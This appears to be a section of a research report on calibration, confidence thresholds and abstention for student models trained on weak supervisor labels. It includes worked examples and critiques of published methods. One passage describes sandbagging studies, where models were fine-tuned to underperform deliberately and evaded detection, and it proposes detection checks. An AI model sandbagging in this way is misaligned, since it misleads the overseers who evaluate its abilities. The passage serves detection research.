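A risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the student's confidences. A threshold is a fixed value on the confidence scale, so it also depends on calibration, which is how closely the student's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the threshold set has 1,000 easier items, the running example's 1,000 test items are harder, and the student reports one of three confidence levels.

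| Stated confidence | Easier items | Right | Harder items | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 760 (95%) | 600 | 550 (91.7%) |
| 80% | 150 | 120 (80%) | 200 | 160 (80%) |
| 60% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| All | 1,000 | 910 | 1,000 | 830 |

The student's confidence separates correct from incorrect answers about equally well on both sets, with an AUROC of 0.70 on the easier items and 0.71 on the harder ones. But only on the easier items are the answers it gives with 95% confidence correct about 95% of the time.

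The usual measure of this mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. The experimenter sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. With $n_m$ of the $n$ answers in bin $m$, the definition used by Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

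In the example, ECE is 0 on the easier items and 0.6 × 0.033 = 0.02 on the harder ones. ECE doesn't measure the direction of the error, so Michael and colleagues also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. On the harder items, overconfidence is 85% − 83%, or 2 points.

A student can have a low ECE even when its confidence doesn't help decide which items it should abstain on. If it reported 83% confidence on every harder item and got 83% of them right, its ECE would be zero, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. ECE also tends to be too high in small samples. With 300 items in ten equal bins and accuracy around 70%, a perfectly calibrated student would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance alone, so small groups of items need few bins.

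The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, does penalise uninformative confidence. On the harder items it is 0.127 for the student in the table and 0.141 for one that always reports 83%. But it also rises with difficulty. The same student scores 0.074 on the easier items, and miscalibration accounts for less than 0.001 of the difference. The Brier score is therefore good for comparing students on the same items, but not for testing whether one student's calibration holds when difficulty changes.

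### Target risk against realised risk

The most useful test measures the threshold's effect directly. The experimenter chooses a target risk, finds the lowest threshold that meets it on the easier items, and applies that threshold unchanged to the harder ones. With a 5% target, the student in the example should answer only when its confidence is 95%.

| Items | Target risk | Realised risk | Coverage |
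|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set (easier) | 5% | 5.0% | 80% |
| New easier items | 5% | 5.2% | 79% |
| Harder items | 5% | 8.3% | 60% |

The student is more cautious on the harder items, where its coverage falls from 80% to 60%, but not cautious enough. Its realised risk there is 8.3%, with a 95% interval of about 6.1% to 10.5%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The row for new easier items is a control. If the risk had jumped there too, the cause would have been a poorly chosen threshold, not the change in difficulty.

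The ECE was only 0.02, but the risk was two thirds above the target because all the miscalibration was among the answers that the student gave. Even perfect calibration would not always keep the risk within the target. If the target were 7.5%, the student could also answer at 80% confidence, since its risk on the easier items would be 7.4%. On the harder items, the risk would be 8.75% even with perfect calibration, because more of the answers there have only 80% confidence.

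Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (*SHIFT-JEV*, 2026) ran a test of this kind on models that choose among listed options. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on true labels from four familiar tasks, set thresholds for a 10% risk, and applied them to nine shifted sets of items in each of three training runs, for 27 tests per model. One confidence score was the model's highest option probability, and the other was a learned combination of signals, including the gap between the two most likely options and the number of options.

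| Model | Confidence score | AURC | Coverage | Average realised risk | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | highest probability | 0.229 | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| 0.6 billion parameters | learned | 0.228 | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| 4 billion parameters | highest probability | 0.090 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| 4 billion parameters | learned | 0.096 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |

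For the smaller model, the two scores rank answers almost identically, but one missed the target three times as often as the other. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a threshold on the highest probability doesn't carry over between tasks with very different numbers of options. For the larger model, both average risks are below 10% even though several tests exceeded 10%, so experimenters should report the realised risk for each shifted set, not just an average. The 27 tests are not independent because they reuse the same items across training runs.

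Overconfidence on hard items seems to be common. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which on average were 88% confident and 79% accurate. To isolate the effect of difficulty, they asked the models to predict a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the probability that the prediction would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They took the actual probabilities from life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. On the easiest versions of the question, the models tended to be underconfident.

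Confidence responded to difficulty much better in some models than in others. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means confidence tracks difficulty fully and 1 means it doesn't respond at all. Reasoning models averaged 0.17 and chat models 0.73. The pattern is similar in mathematics. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.018 for Qwen3-4B on grade-school problems, but severe overconfidence for Llama models on AIME contest problems.

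### Calibration inside the supervisor-error region

Overall calibration can hide large errors on the items the supervisor gets wrong. The student's 170 mistakes on the harder items, 120 of them inside the supervisor-error region, might divide like this:

| Stated confidence | Outside the region | Inside the region |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 of 500 wrong (3%) | 35 of 100 wrong (35%) |
| 80% | 10 of 120 wrong (8%) | 30 of 80 wrong (38%) |
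| 60% | 25 of 80 wrong (31%) | 55 of 120 wrong (46%) |

Outside the region, the student is 4 points underconfident. Inside it, the student's average confidence is 77% and its accuracy is 60%, so it is 17 points overconfident. At the 95% threshold, the realised risk is 3% outside the region and 35% inside.

The experimenter should report results for both groups, but a gap between them does not prove that the student's confidence is faulty. The two models tend to fail on the same items, so selecting items by the supervisor's errors also changes the student's error rate. For example, if a student is 80% confident on each of 100 items, it should get 80 right, and suppose it does. If the supervisor is wrong on 30 of the items, and those include 12 of the student's 20 mistakes, the student is right on 18 of those 30 (60%) and on 62 of the other 70 (89%). It looks badly overconfident on the first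 group and underconfident on the second, though its confidence matches its accuracy across all 100 items.

The student could avoid this pattern only if it could identify the items its supervisor gets wrong. A fair comparison is therefore with the ceiling model's calibration on the same 300 items. If the ceiling model is overconfident by 8 points there and the student by 17, training on weak labels may account for the 9-point difference.

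Experimenters can also choose groups of items without using the answer key, such as items on which the supervisor has low confidence or items that a separate classifier predicts the supervisor will get wrong. If such a group can be recognised from the items alone, overconfidence on it is stronger evidence against the student, because the student could have used the same information.

### Choosing the shift

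For their easy-to-hard split in chess, Burns and colleagues used true labels to fine-tune models on puzzles, usually 50,000 of them, rated below a cut-off between 800 and 1300. On puzzles somewhat above the cut-off, often up to a rating of 1500 or higher, the fine-tuned models generally beat the same models without fine-tuning. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, they did no better, and sometimes slightly worse.

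For language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained models on items below various cut-offs in their difficulty levels, which were based on model size, keeping the number of items the same. Accuracy on the full test set generally rose as they allowed harder training items, but small models got worse once the items exceeded their ability. Large models often did well after training on easy items alone. In a preliminary test with difficulty ratings from GPT-4, training on the easiest 30% or 50% of items also worked very well, though noise in the ratings may have made the split easier than it looked.

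These experiments used true labels throughout, so they separate the effect of difficulty from that of wrong labels, but they measured only accuracy. To study abstention, an experimenter could set the confidence threshold on puzzles rated below 1200 and report the realised risk at 1200 to 1600, 1600 to 2000 and above 2000. This would show up to what difficulty the threshold can be trusted.

The rating must measure difficulty for the student. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of models to questions in six datasets. Their model gives the chance of a right answer as

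$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

where $\theta$ is a model's ability and $\beta$ the item's difficulty. Human measures such as school grade and expert rating correlated weakly with these estimates or not at all. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty on one set of math problems and −0.08 on another. A split by school grade could therefore leave the student with two sets that are equally hard.

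Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten difficulty levels and fine-tuned models on one level at a time. Gains were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank with distance, and some models did worse at distant levels than before fine-tuning. Earlier studies had found that training on easy data worked almost as well as training on hard data, perhaps because those studies split items into only two or three groups by human ratings. Experimenters using this method should leave the student and supervisor out of the difficulty estimates, because defining hard items by the student's own mistakes would in itself make the student look overconfident.

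A new subject or dataset is easier to arrange, but its effect is harder to predict. After fine-tuning and recalibration, Saeed and colleagues' models had an ECE of 0.02 to 0.04 on familiar tasks and 0.11 to 0.17 on bank customers' requests and financial news. When only the proportions of the correct labels in a news-sorting task changed, ECE stayed below 0.05. A threshold that still works after such a mild shift has barely been tested, so the experimenter should also report how far accuracy fell.

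Using a weaker supervisor changes the labels, and therefore the student trained on them, but leaves the items unchanged. This tests whether a threshold chosen for one student works for another. With items from a later period, such as exam questions written after the student's pretraining, the student can't have memorised the answers. But the subjects and style of the questions may also have changed, so a failure would not show which difference caused it.

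Under distribution shift, the student may not be accurate enough to be given the larger share of the decisions. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that plain weak-to-strong training often left the student less accurate than its supervisors, which means a negative PGR. Their method, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one while it trains the student. RAVEN outperformed the alternatives by over 30% on shifted image, text and preference tasks, and matched or beat them on unshifted ones. It also gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors.

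Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee that a threshold will still work on harder items, so a student trained with RAVEN needs the same comparison of target and realised risk. The experimenter should also measure the supervisor's accuracy on the harder items. If the student is less accurate than the supervisor there, returning more items to the supervisor could reduce total error, even though that would be a bad policy on the easier items.

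### How training on weak labels changes confidence

Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, but training the student on just the most confident ones helped only when the labels were poor. One likely reason is that filtering causes a distribution shift by discarding at least 80% of the training items, including most of those with low-confidence labels, so the student trains on a small and unusually easy sample. When the labels are better, removing errors may help less than losing those items hurts.

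A well-calibrated supervisor doesn't guarantee a well-calibrated student. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a limit on how far the two can differ. For a yes/no task, it is equivalent to

$$\big|\text{ECE}_{\text{student}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{supervisor}}\big| \le \sqrt{1-e^{-d}}$$

where $d$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The limit is loose unless the student nearly copies its supervisor. If the supervisor always gave its answer 70% and the student gave the same answer 90%, $d$ would be about 0.15 and their ECEs could differ by up to 0.38.

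Yao and colleagues also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to recognise harmless responses, using 4,000 examples for weak supervision. Larger students tended to have higher ECE. As the supervisor grew, the student's ECE first fell and then rose. Longer training on the weak labels lowered both ECE and accuracy, moving them towards the supervisor's values. The largest GPT-2 student ended up less accurate than the smallest GPT-2 model that supervised it. A falling ECE can therefore be a sign that the student is copying its supervisor.

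The form of the labels also affects calibration. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a small language model trained only on its teacher's top choices became calibrated to those choices, meaning its confidence matched how often the teacher made the same choice, while a model trained on the teacher's full probabilities did not. In the running example, a student calibrated to the weak labels would have an average confidence of 77%, its rate of agreement with the supervisor, but would be right 83% of the time. It would be underconfident on average but could still be very confident in the 120 errors it shares with its supervisor.

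The confidence loss used by Burns and colleagues changes the meaning of confidence more directly. It trains the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's probability and the student's own current answer:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{weak}} + \alpha\,s$$

Here $p_{\text{weak}}$ is the supervisor's probability of "yes", and $s$ is 1 if the student's current probability of "yes" is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold is set so that half of each training batch counts as "yes". The weight $\alpha$ rises during the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. If $\alpha$ is 0.75 and the supervisor's probability of "yes" is 30%, the student's target is 82.5% when $s = 1$ and 7.5% when $s = 0$.

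With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target puts at least 75% on the answer the student already prefers, even if the supervisor is certain of the opposite. A student that fitted these targets perfectly would never report confidence below 75%, however often it was wrong. The order of its confidences may still be informative, but the experimenter has to measure its calibration again and can't reuse a threshold from a student trained without the loss.

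Researchers can sometimes improve calibration without true labels. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) correct a strong model by comparing it with a weaker one that is better calibrated. Suppose the strong model gives an event a 10% probability on half of the items and 70% on the other half, while a calibrated reference always gives 50%. The strong model's average is 40%, which is too low if the reference is calibrated. Under squared error, the smallest correction raises the strong model's values to 20% and 80%.

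On three families of 8-billion-parameter models, this method reduced ECE by over 40% on common benchmarks. But the reference for each model was its own version from before instruction training, which is very different from a much smaller supervisor. The method's guarantee also requires the reference to be at least nearly calibrated, and nobody can check that on hard items without labels.

### Guarantees and the assumption that fails

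Several methods choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee on risk. One is selection with guaranteed risk (SGR). *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra. For each candidate threshold, SGR uses the errors in a labelled calibration set to calculate an upper limit on the true risk, adjusted for trying many thresholds. Among the thresholds whose limit is below the target, it picks the one with the highest coverage.

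This corrects for luck in the calibration set. In the running example, 40 of the student's 800 confident answers on the easier items were wrong. That is exactly 5%, so the true risk could easily be higher. To be 90% sure that it is at most 5%, the experimenter would need to see no more than about 31 errors, and fewer after correcting for testing several thresholds.

But the guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration and test items behave like random draws from the same pool. Choosing harder test items breaks this assumption, and a larger calibration set of easy items doesn't restore it. Exchangeability can also fail when the items stay the same but the procedure that produces the confidence scores changes after calibration, as *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) describes. Retraining the student or changing its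 prompt after setting the threshold would have this effect.

It also matters which risk a guarantee limits. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) notes that one existing approach bounds the probability that a model both answers and is wrong. In the example, the student answers wrongly on 50 of the 1,000 harder items, so that probability is 5%, although 8.3% of its answers are wrong. A student can satisfy such a bound just by answering less often.

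Some methods replace exchangeability with covariate shift, the assumption that the mix of items changes but the chance of error on any given item does not. They give more weight to calibration items that resemble the new ones. This can't help if the weights depend only on the confidence score and the score's meaning has changed. Reweighting the easier items to match the harder set's confidence levels would still predict a 5% risk of error at 95% confidence. Reweighting also can't help if no checkable item resembles the hard ones.

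Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, study guarantees that limit risk and require a minimum coverage, so that a method can't succeed by abstaining on almost everything. They assume that no type of item is more than a fixed number of times as common in the new data as in the old. They prove that without knowing the weights or assuming more about the shift, no procedure can give a reliable guarantee in every such case, however much data it has.

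Liu and colleagues tested their method in 1,024 simulated settings. It issued a guarantee in 583 when given the true weights, but in only 8 when it estimated them. None of these guarantees failed. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact missed its targets by a statistically significant margin in 662 settings. When Liu and colleagues moved from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, their method issued no guarantee.

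Saeed and colleagues' results show why a coverage requirement matters. Their full method never exceeded a 5% target on shifted items, but only because it answered 0% of them with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger. With a 10% target, it answered 33% and 60% of them, and exceeded the target in 4 and 6 of the 27 tests, respectively. Saeed and colleagues acknowledge that no guarantee is possible for shifts that the calibration data don't represent.

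Saeed and colleagues' most promising rule was to set one threshold on familiar items and another on two different datasets, then apply the stricter one everywhere. This reduced the violations at 10% to 3 and 2, and lowered the larger model's coverage from 60.1% to 52.7%. The equivalent in a weak-to-strong experiment would be to set separate thresholds on the easiest and hardest checkable items and use the stricter one. They found the rule only after seeing the results, so it still needs a test on new data.

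## Checking what a good abstention score shows

Student A abstained on 50% of its supervisor's errors, while random abstention would have caught 20%. This doesn't prove that the student detected those errors. It may abstain on anything that looks hard, on questions where the supervisor was uncertain, or on questions it could answer correctly, or it may respond to patterns specific to one supervisor. Each explanation can be tested with a control, and most controls need only predictions the experimenter has already saved.

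### Abstaining on whatever looks hard

Supervisors make more mistakes on hard items, so a student that declines hard items will catch many of those mistakes even if it has learned nothing about its supervisor. To measure this effect, the experimenter can limit the error-predicting classifier described earlier to an item's length, topic and difficulty, then select the 200 scoring items with the highest predicted chance of an error. If these items contain 48% of the supervisor's errors, Student A's 50% is barely better than the classifier's result. If they contain 30%, A is responding to something that the simple features don't capture.

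As before, the difficulty ratings should come from models other than the student. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) defines difficulty relative to a population of answerers, and confidence relative to one model and its response. Ratings based on the student's own mistakes would mix difficulty with confidence, so controlling for difficulty would also remove the student's knowledge of its own limits.

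Without a classifier, the experimenter can compare items of similar difficulty. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 180 of 400 hard items and 120 of 600 easy ones, and Student A declines 160 hard items and 40 easy ones. Declining the same number of items at random within each group would catch 72 + 8 = 80 errors on average, compared with 60 for declining 200 at random from all the items. Student A caught 150, which is 90 more than 60, and this rough measure of difficulty explains 20 of those 90.

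*Trust Functions* applied a control of this kind to training labels for chess puzzles. Its filter kept the labels most likely to be right, and these tended to belong to easier puzzles. To separate the two effects, the researchers also trained students on randomly chosen puzzles of matching difficulty:

| Training puzzles | 1.7-billion-parameter student | 14-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
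| Random | 22.1% | 38.1% |
| Random, with matching difficulty | 24.8% | 35.9% |
| Selected by the filter | 25.4% | 44.1% |

Difficulty explains most of the smaller student's gain but none of the larger student's. The explanation for an abstention score could also depend on the student's size, so a score that passes the control with one student is only weak evidence that it would pass with a student of a different size.

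The eight counts recommended earlier provide another check. They show how often each student declines items in each of the four groups:

| | Both right (650) | Only supervisor right (50) | Only student right (180) | Both wrong (120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A declines | 5% | 40% | 39% | 67% |
| Student B declines | 8% | 80% | 6% | 83% |
| Perfect detector of supervisor errors | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

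Student A declines about 40% of the items that only it gets wrong and about 40% of those that only the supervisor gets wrong, as we would expect if A were responding to difficulty in general. Student B tracks its own errors. On items B would get right, it is no more likely to decline when the supervisor is wrong than when the supervisor is right, so its recall of 37% comes almost entirely from errors it shares with the supervisor.

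Items that one model gets right and another gets wrong are useful because shared results can hide information that a model's activations carry about its own correctness. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Another model's activations usually worked about as well as the model's own, partly because both models were right or both were wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. On the remaining factual questions, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, but they had no advantage in mathematics.

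Some evidence suggests that abstention depends on more than question difficulty. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked GPT-4o 1,000 four-choice factual questions, then repeated them with an option to abstain. They predicted abstention in the second round from the model's first-round confidence, question difficulty, the availability of relevant outside information and features of the wording. The standardised effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any other predictor. But confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of only 0.106, which leaves much of the variation in abstention unexplained.

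In a weak-to-strong experiment, the same kind of regression could include a term for supervisor errors:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{abstain})}{1-P(\text{abstain})} = \beta_0 + \beta_C\,\text{confidence} + \beta_D\,\text{difficulty} + \beta_W\,w$$

Here $w$ is 1 if the supervisor is wrong and 0 otherwise, and confidence is the student's confidence in its own answer, measured without an abstention option. If $\beta_W$ is near zero, difficulty and the student's confidence account for the recall. If it is clearly positive, the student is responding to something else about the items its supervisor gets wrong.

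The regression should also control for prompt length. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested whether models' self-assessments still predicted correct answers after doing so. On its standard tasks, adding confidence raised R² by 0.061, and adding self-rated effort raised it by 0.097. A student's rating of the effort an item needs might therefore be a stronger rival predictor than its stated confidence.

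### Repeating the supervisor's doubts

A student can learn where its supervisor is unsure even if it never sees the supervisor's labels on the scoring set. Weak labels are often probabilities, so training on them can teach the student to be unsure about the same kinds of items.

The control is to decline the 200 items on which the supervisor is least confident. On a yes/no task, a calibrated supervisor is wrong on at most about half of these, so this rule catches no more than about 100 of the 300 errors, a recall of 33%. Student A's 150 is well above that limit. Student B's 110 is too close to it to be evidence that B does more than follow this rule. The limit is higher with four options, because the supervisor's answer can have as little as a 25% chance of being right, and it doesn't apply if the supervisor is overconfident. The experimenter should therefore calculate the rule's actual recall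 instead of relying on the limit.

Separate results for hesitant and confident errors provide a finer test. Suppose Student A's 200 abstentions divide as follows, for the calibrated supervisor described earlier:

| Supervisor's confidence | Supervisor errors declined | Correct supervisor labels declined |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75% | 135 of 240 (56%) | 45 of 360 (13%) |
| 75% or above | 15 of 60 (25%) | 5 of 340 (1%) |

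Most of the recall comes from errors that the supervisor was unsure about. But A also declines a quarter of the confident errors and hardly any of the confident correct labels, so its abstentions provide information that the supervisor's confidence doesn't. If A had declined only one of the 60 confident errors, its overall recall would still have been 45%, but it would have been almost useless for finding them.

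A more direct test is to train a second student on the supervisor's yes/no answers instead of its probabilities. If the second student's recall is much lower than the first's at the same coverage, the first student had probably learned the supervisor's uncertainty from the probabilities. The comparison should use equal coverage rather than the same threshold because the form of the labels also affects the student's calibration.

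### Declining work it could do

Forcing a student to answer the items it declined shows how often it would have been right on them. Student A would have been right on 100 of its 200 declined items and Student B on 60. If a student would have been right on 160 of 200, about the same rate as on the whole test, whether it abstained would have little to do with whether it would have been wrong.

Kumaran and colleagues' experiment is a good model for this control because it used the same questions with and without the abstention option. GPT-4o answered 63.7% correctly when it had to choose. With the option, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6%. If its underlying answers had stayed the same, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined ((63.7 − 30.0) / 56.6). It was right on 69% of the questions it did answer, so it gave up many correct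 answers for a small gain in accuracy.

The estimate is rough because, on 18% of the questions, GPT-4o's preferred substantive option in the second round differed from the answer it had chosen in the first. The prompt also encouraged abstention with a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. An experimenter who finds a result like this should try a more neutral prompt before attributing the result to the student.

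A model can be right to decline items it could probably answer. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. On hard mathematics problems, the model trained with $\lambda = 0$ was right 88.6% of the time and hardly ever abstained. With $\lambda = 10$, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34.4% of the problems.

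The second version was right on about 63% of all the problems, so roughly three quarters of its abstentions replaced answers that the first version would have got right. Those abstentions can still be reasonable, because with $\lambda = 10$ a model should answer only when its confidence is at least 10/11, or about 91%. The forced-answer score therefore has to be judged against the penalty for errors.

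Training can also produce abstention unrelated to ability. On logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues found that the $\lambda = 10$ model declined 97% of the easy ones at about step 80 and 10% by step 300. With $\lambda = 20$, a model eventually declined everything. Testing several saved versions of the student would show whether a high recall is a temporary effect of training.

Forced answers are less useful if the student underperforms deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Prompting did not reliably bring out the models' full ability, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task worked consistently.

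If an experimenter suspects that scores on forced answers are too low, they can repeat the test after training a copy of the student on a correct example from outside the scoring set. Some ordinary models in the auditing game also improved after this training, so improvement alone doesn't prove sandbagging. Stronger evidence would be a large improvement on declined items and little change on the others, with no similar pattern in a comparison student.

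### Learning one supervisor's habits

To check whether a student has only learned one supervisor's weaknesses, the experimenter also scores the same 200 abstentions against the errors of a second supervisor of matched accuracy.

Suppose each supervisor is wrong on 300 items and they share 150 of these errors. Student A, trained by the first supervisor, might divide its abstentions like this:

| Items | Number | Student A declines |
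|---|---|---|
| Both supervisors wrong | 150 | 90 (60%) |
| Only the first wrong | 150 | 60 (40%) |
| Only the second wrong | 150 | 20 (13%) |
| Neither wrong | 550 | 30 (5%) |

Recall falls from 50% to 37% when the second supervisor replaces the first, but the errors that both supervisors make cause the difference to look small. A declines 40% of the items that only the first supervisor gets wrong and 13% of the items that only the second gets wrong. If A were only avoiding hard items, and the two sets were equally hard, these rates would be about the same.

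The experimenter should then train a new copy of the student under the second supervisor. If the new student declines mostly the second supervisor's errors, the abstentions depend on the supervisor's labels. If it also declines mostly the first supervisor's errors, those items probably have some other feature that makes both students abstain.

Learning a supervisor's habits is useful if that supervisor will stay in place, but not if a small model is standing in for a person. The swap is also worth repeating with another student, because *Accuracy Is Not Value* shows that which supervisors are best and which are redundant depends on the student.

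### An audit of Lang and colleagues' method

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Lang and colleagues, is a useful case for these controls because it describes its system as abstaining. The student is Qwen-14B, and the supervisors are GPT-2 and the larger Qwen-1.8B. The three tasks are yes/no versions of SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (reading questions) and CosmosQA (commonsense questions about short texts).

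The method depends on a classifier called P(IK), for "probability that I know". To train it, Lang and colleagues had the strong model answer ARC, a separate set of science questions, and marked each response right or wrong using the true answers. The classifier learned to predict this mark from the question. They replaced the weak label with the strong model's own answer where the classifier's estimate was above 0.8.

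Elsewhere, the method smoothed the weak label by mixing it with the labels of similar items in the batch:

$$\text{new label} = 0.9 \times \text{weak label} + 0.1 \times \text{weighted average of the batch's labels}$$

This smoothing changes a label's probability by at most 10 percentage points, so it can reverse only weak labels that started between about 44% and 56%.

The method had the highest PGR in all six combinations of supervisor and task:

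| Supervisor and task | Plain training | Best rival method | Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 0.460 | 0.610 | 0.648 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 0.039 | 0.055 | 0.149 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 0.214 | 0.307 | 0.352 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 0.448 | 0.604 | 0.708 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 0.176 | 0.401 | 0.407 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 0.212 | 0.361 | 0.446 |

Some of the method's leads over its best rival are small. On SciQ with GPT-2, its accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 82.2% for the confidence loss. On a test set of 1,000 items, a difference of 1.1 points could easily be chance, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The 5.4-point lead over plain training is much more convincing.

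A bigger problem is that the method uses true labels from ARC, while plain training and the confidence loss use none when training the student. The paper's ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, help to separate the effect of these labels. All of them use the Qwen-1.8B supervisor:

| Version | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.448 | 0.176 | 0.212 |
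| Smoothing without the classifier | 0.631 | 0.306 | 0.211 |
| Classifier trained but not used to choose labels | 0.644 | 0.331 | 0.297 |
| Classifier without smoothing | 0.670 | 0.381 | 0.377 |
| Full method | 0.708 | 0.407 | 0.446 |

In the third row, which is the fairest baseline, the student learned from the ARC answers through the shared model but still trained on every weak label. This alone produced about 75% of the full method's gain over plain training on SciQ, 67% on BoolQ and 36% on CosmosQA. Choosing labels still helped on every task, but less than the comparison with plain training suggests. Smoothing had a surprisingly large effect on SciQ for such a small change to the labels, so repeated training runs would be valuable.

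Lang and colleagues also replaced ARC with two other datasets, CosmosQA and Winogrande. Accuracy stayed between 89.8% and 90.7% on SciQ and between 83.0% and 83.4% on BoolQ, compared with 88.1% and 80.9% for plain training. The method therefore needs some true labels, but they don't have to come from one particular source.

The classifier worked less well further from its training data. The paper compares classifiers trained on each task's own questions with one trained only on ARC:

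| Task | AUROC, trained on the same task | AUROC, trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| BoolQ | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| CosmosQA | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Winogrande | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The paper concludes that the classifier generalises to some degree across tasks and difficulties. That is fair for the first three tasks, but on GSM8K's math word problems the ARC classifier ranked items slightly worse than chance. The paper also doesn't report PGR for GSM8K or Winogrande, the two hardest sets. The evidence is weakest on the hard, unfamiliar questions that motivate weak supervision.

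The classifier also may not measure what the strong model knows about itself. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained two large models to predict whether Llama3-70B would answer exam questions correctly. Llama3-70B was right in 77.6% of its predictions about itself, and Qwen2.5-72B was right in 78.2% of its predictions about Llama. P(IK) may therefore mostly estimate how hard a question is. Training the same classifier on an unrelated model to predict the strong model's correctness would test this.

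The paper's examples suggest that the classifier may also predict the strong model's mistakes by recognising false answers, which could work if the strong model tends to answer "yes". Of the six science items presented, the three with P(IK) above 99% all propose a correct answer, and the three below 14% all propose a wrong one, such as "acid snow" for what forms when certain gases dissolve in rain. The paper explains the scores by saying that harder problems get lower ones. Six chosen examples can't settle this, but reporting AUROC separately for true and false proposed answers would.

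None of these results measures abstention in the sense used here, because the student answers every test item. The selection rule also doesn't estimate whether the weak label is wrong, so it replaces correct weak labels when P(IK) is high and keeps wrong ones when P(IK) is low. The published accuracies show only that, with GPT-2 on 1,000 SciQ items, the student would correct at least 186 of the supervisor's 353 errors. They don't show which of the student's 167 errors it could have avoided by declining to answer.

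The same P(IK) scores could be used to decide when to abstain at test time, and most of the missing measurements would then need only saved predictions:

| Measurement | Reported | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and PGR | yes | none |
| AUROC of P(IK) | yes, for classifiers trained without weak labels | none |
| Share of weak labels replaced, and accuracy before and after | no | P(IK), both labels and the true label for each training item |
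| Supervisor-error recall, abstention precision and false-abstention rate | no | P(IK), supervisor's label and true label for each test item |
| Selective risk, risk-coverage curve and AUGRC | no | P(IK), student's answer and true label for each test item |
| Calibration inside the supervisor-error region | no | all of the test data above |

The paper's two supervisors don't work as the swap control because one is much more accurate than the other. A difference between them could come from the number of errors instead of their pattern.

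### The closest existing measurements

A limited search in December 2026 found no weak-to-strong or sandwiching study that scores a model's abstentions directly against its supervisor's errors. *Trust Functions* comes closest. It predicts whether each weak label is right and scores those predictions against the truth. With a 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor, the predictions had an average AUROC of 0.92 on five question-answering datasets, and 97.5% of the labels it kept were correct.

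The scores behind the average range from 0.76 on questions about social situations to 1.00 on OpenBookQA. The perfect score is suspicious because EleutherAI's small supervisor also had near-perfect results on that dataset. The predictions also rely on the supervisor's internal activations, so the method can't be used directly when the supervisor is a person.

A test on chess puzzles suggests how much worse a student might predict the supervisor's errors if it sees only the item. Predictions based on the supervisor's activations had an AUROC of 0.96 when the activations came from after it had produced its move, but 0.74 when they came from the end of the question. A strong student might do better than 0.74 because it understands the position better than the supervisor does, but it would not see the supervisor's answer.

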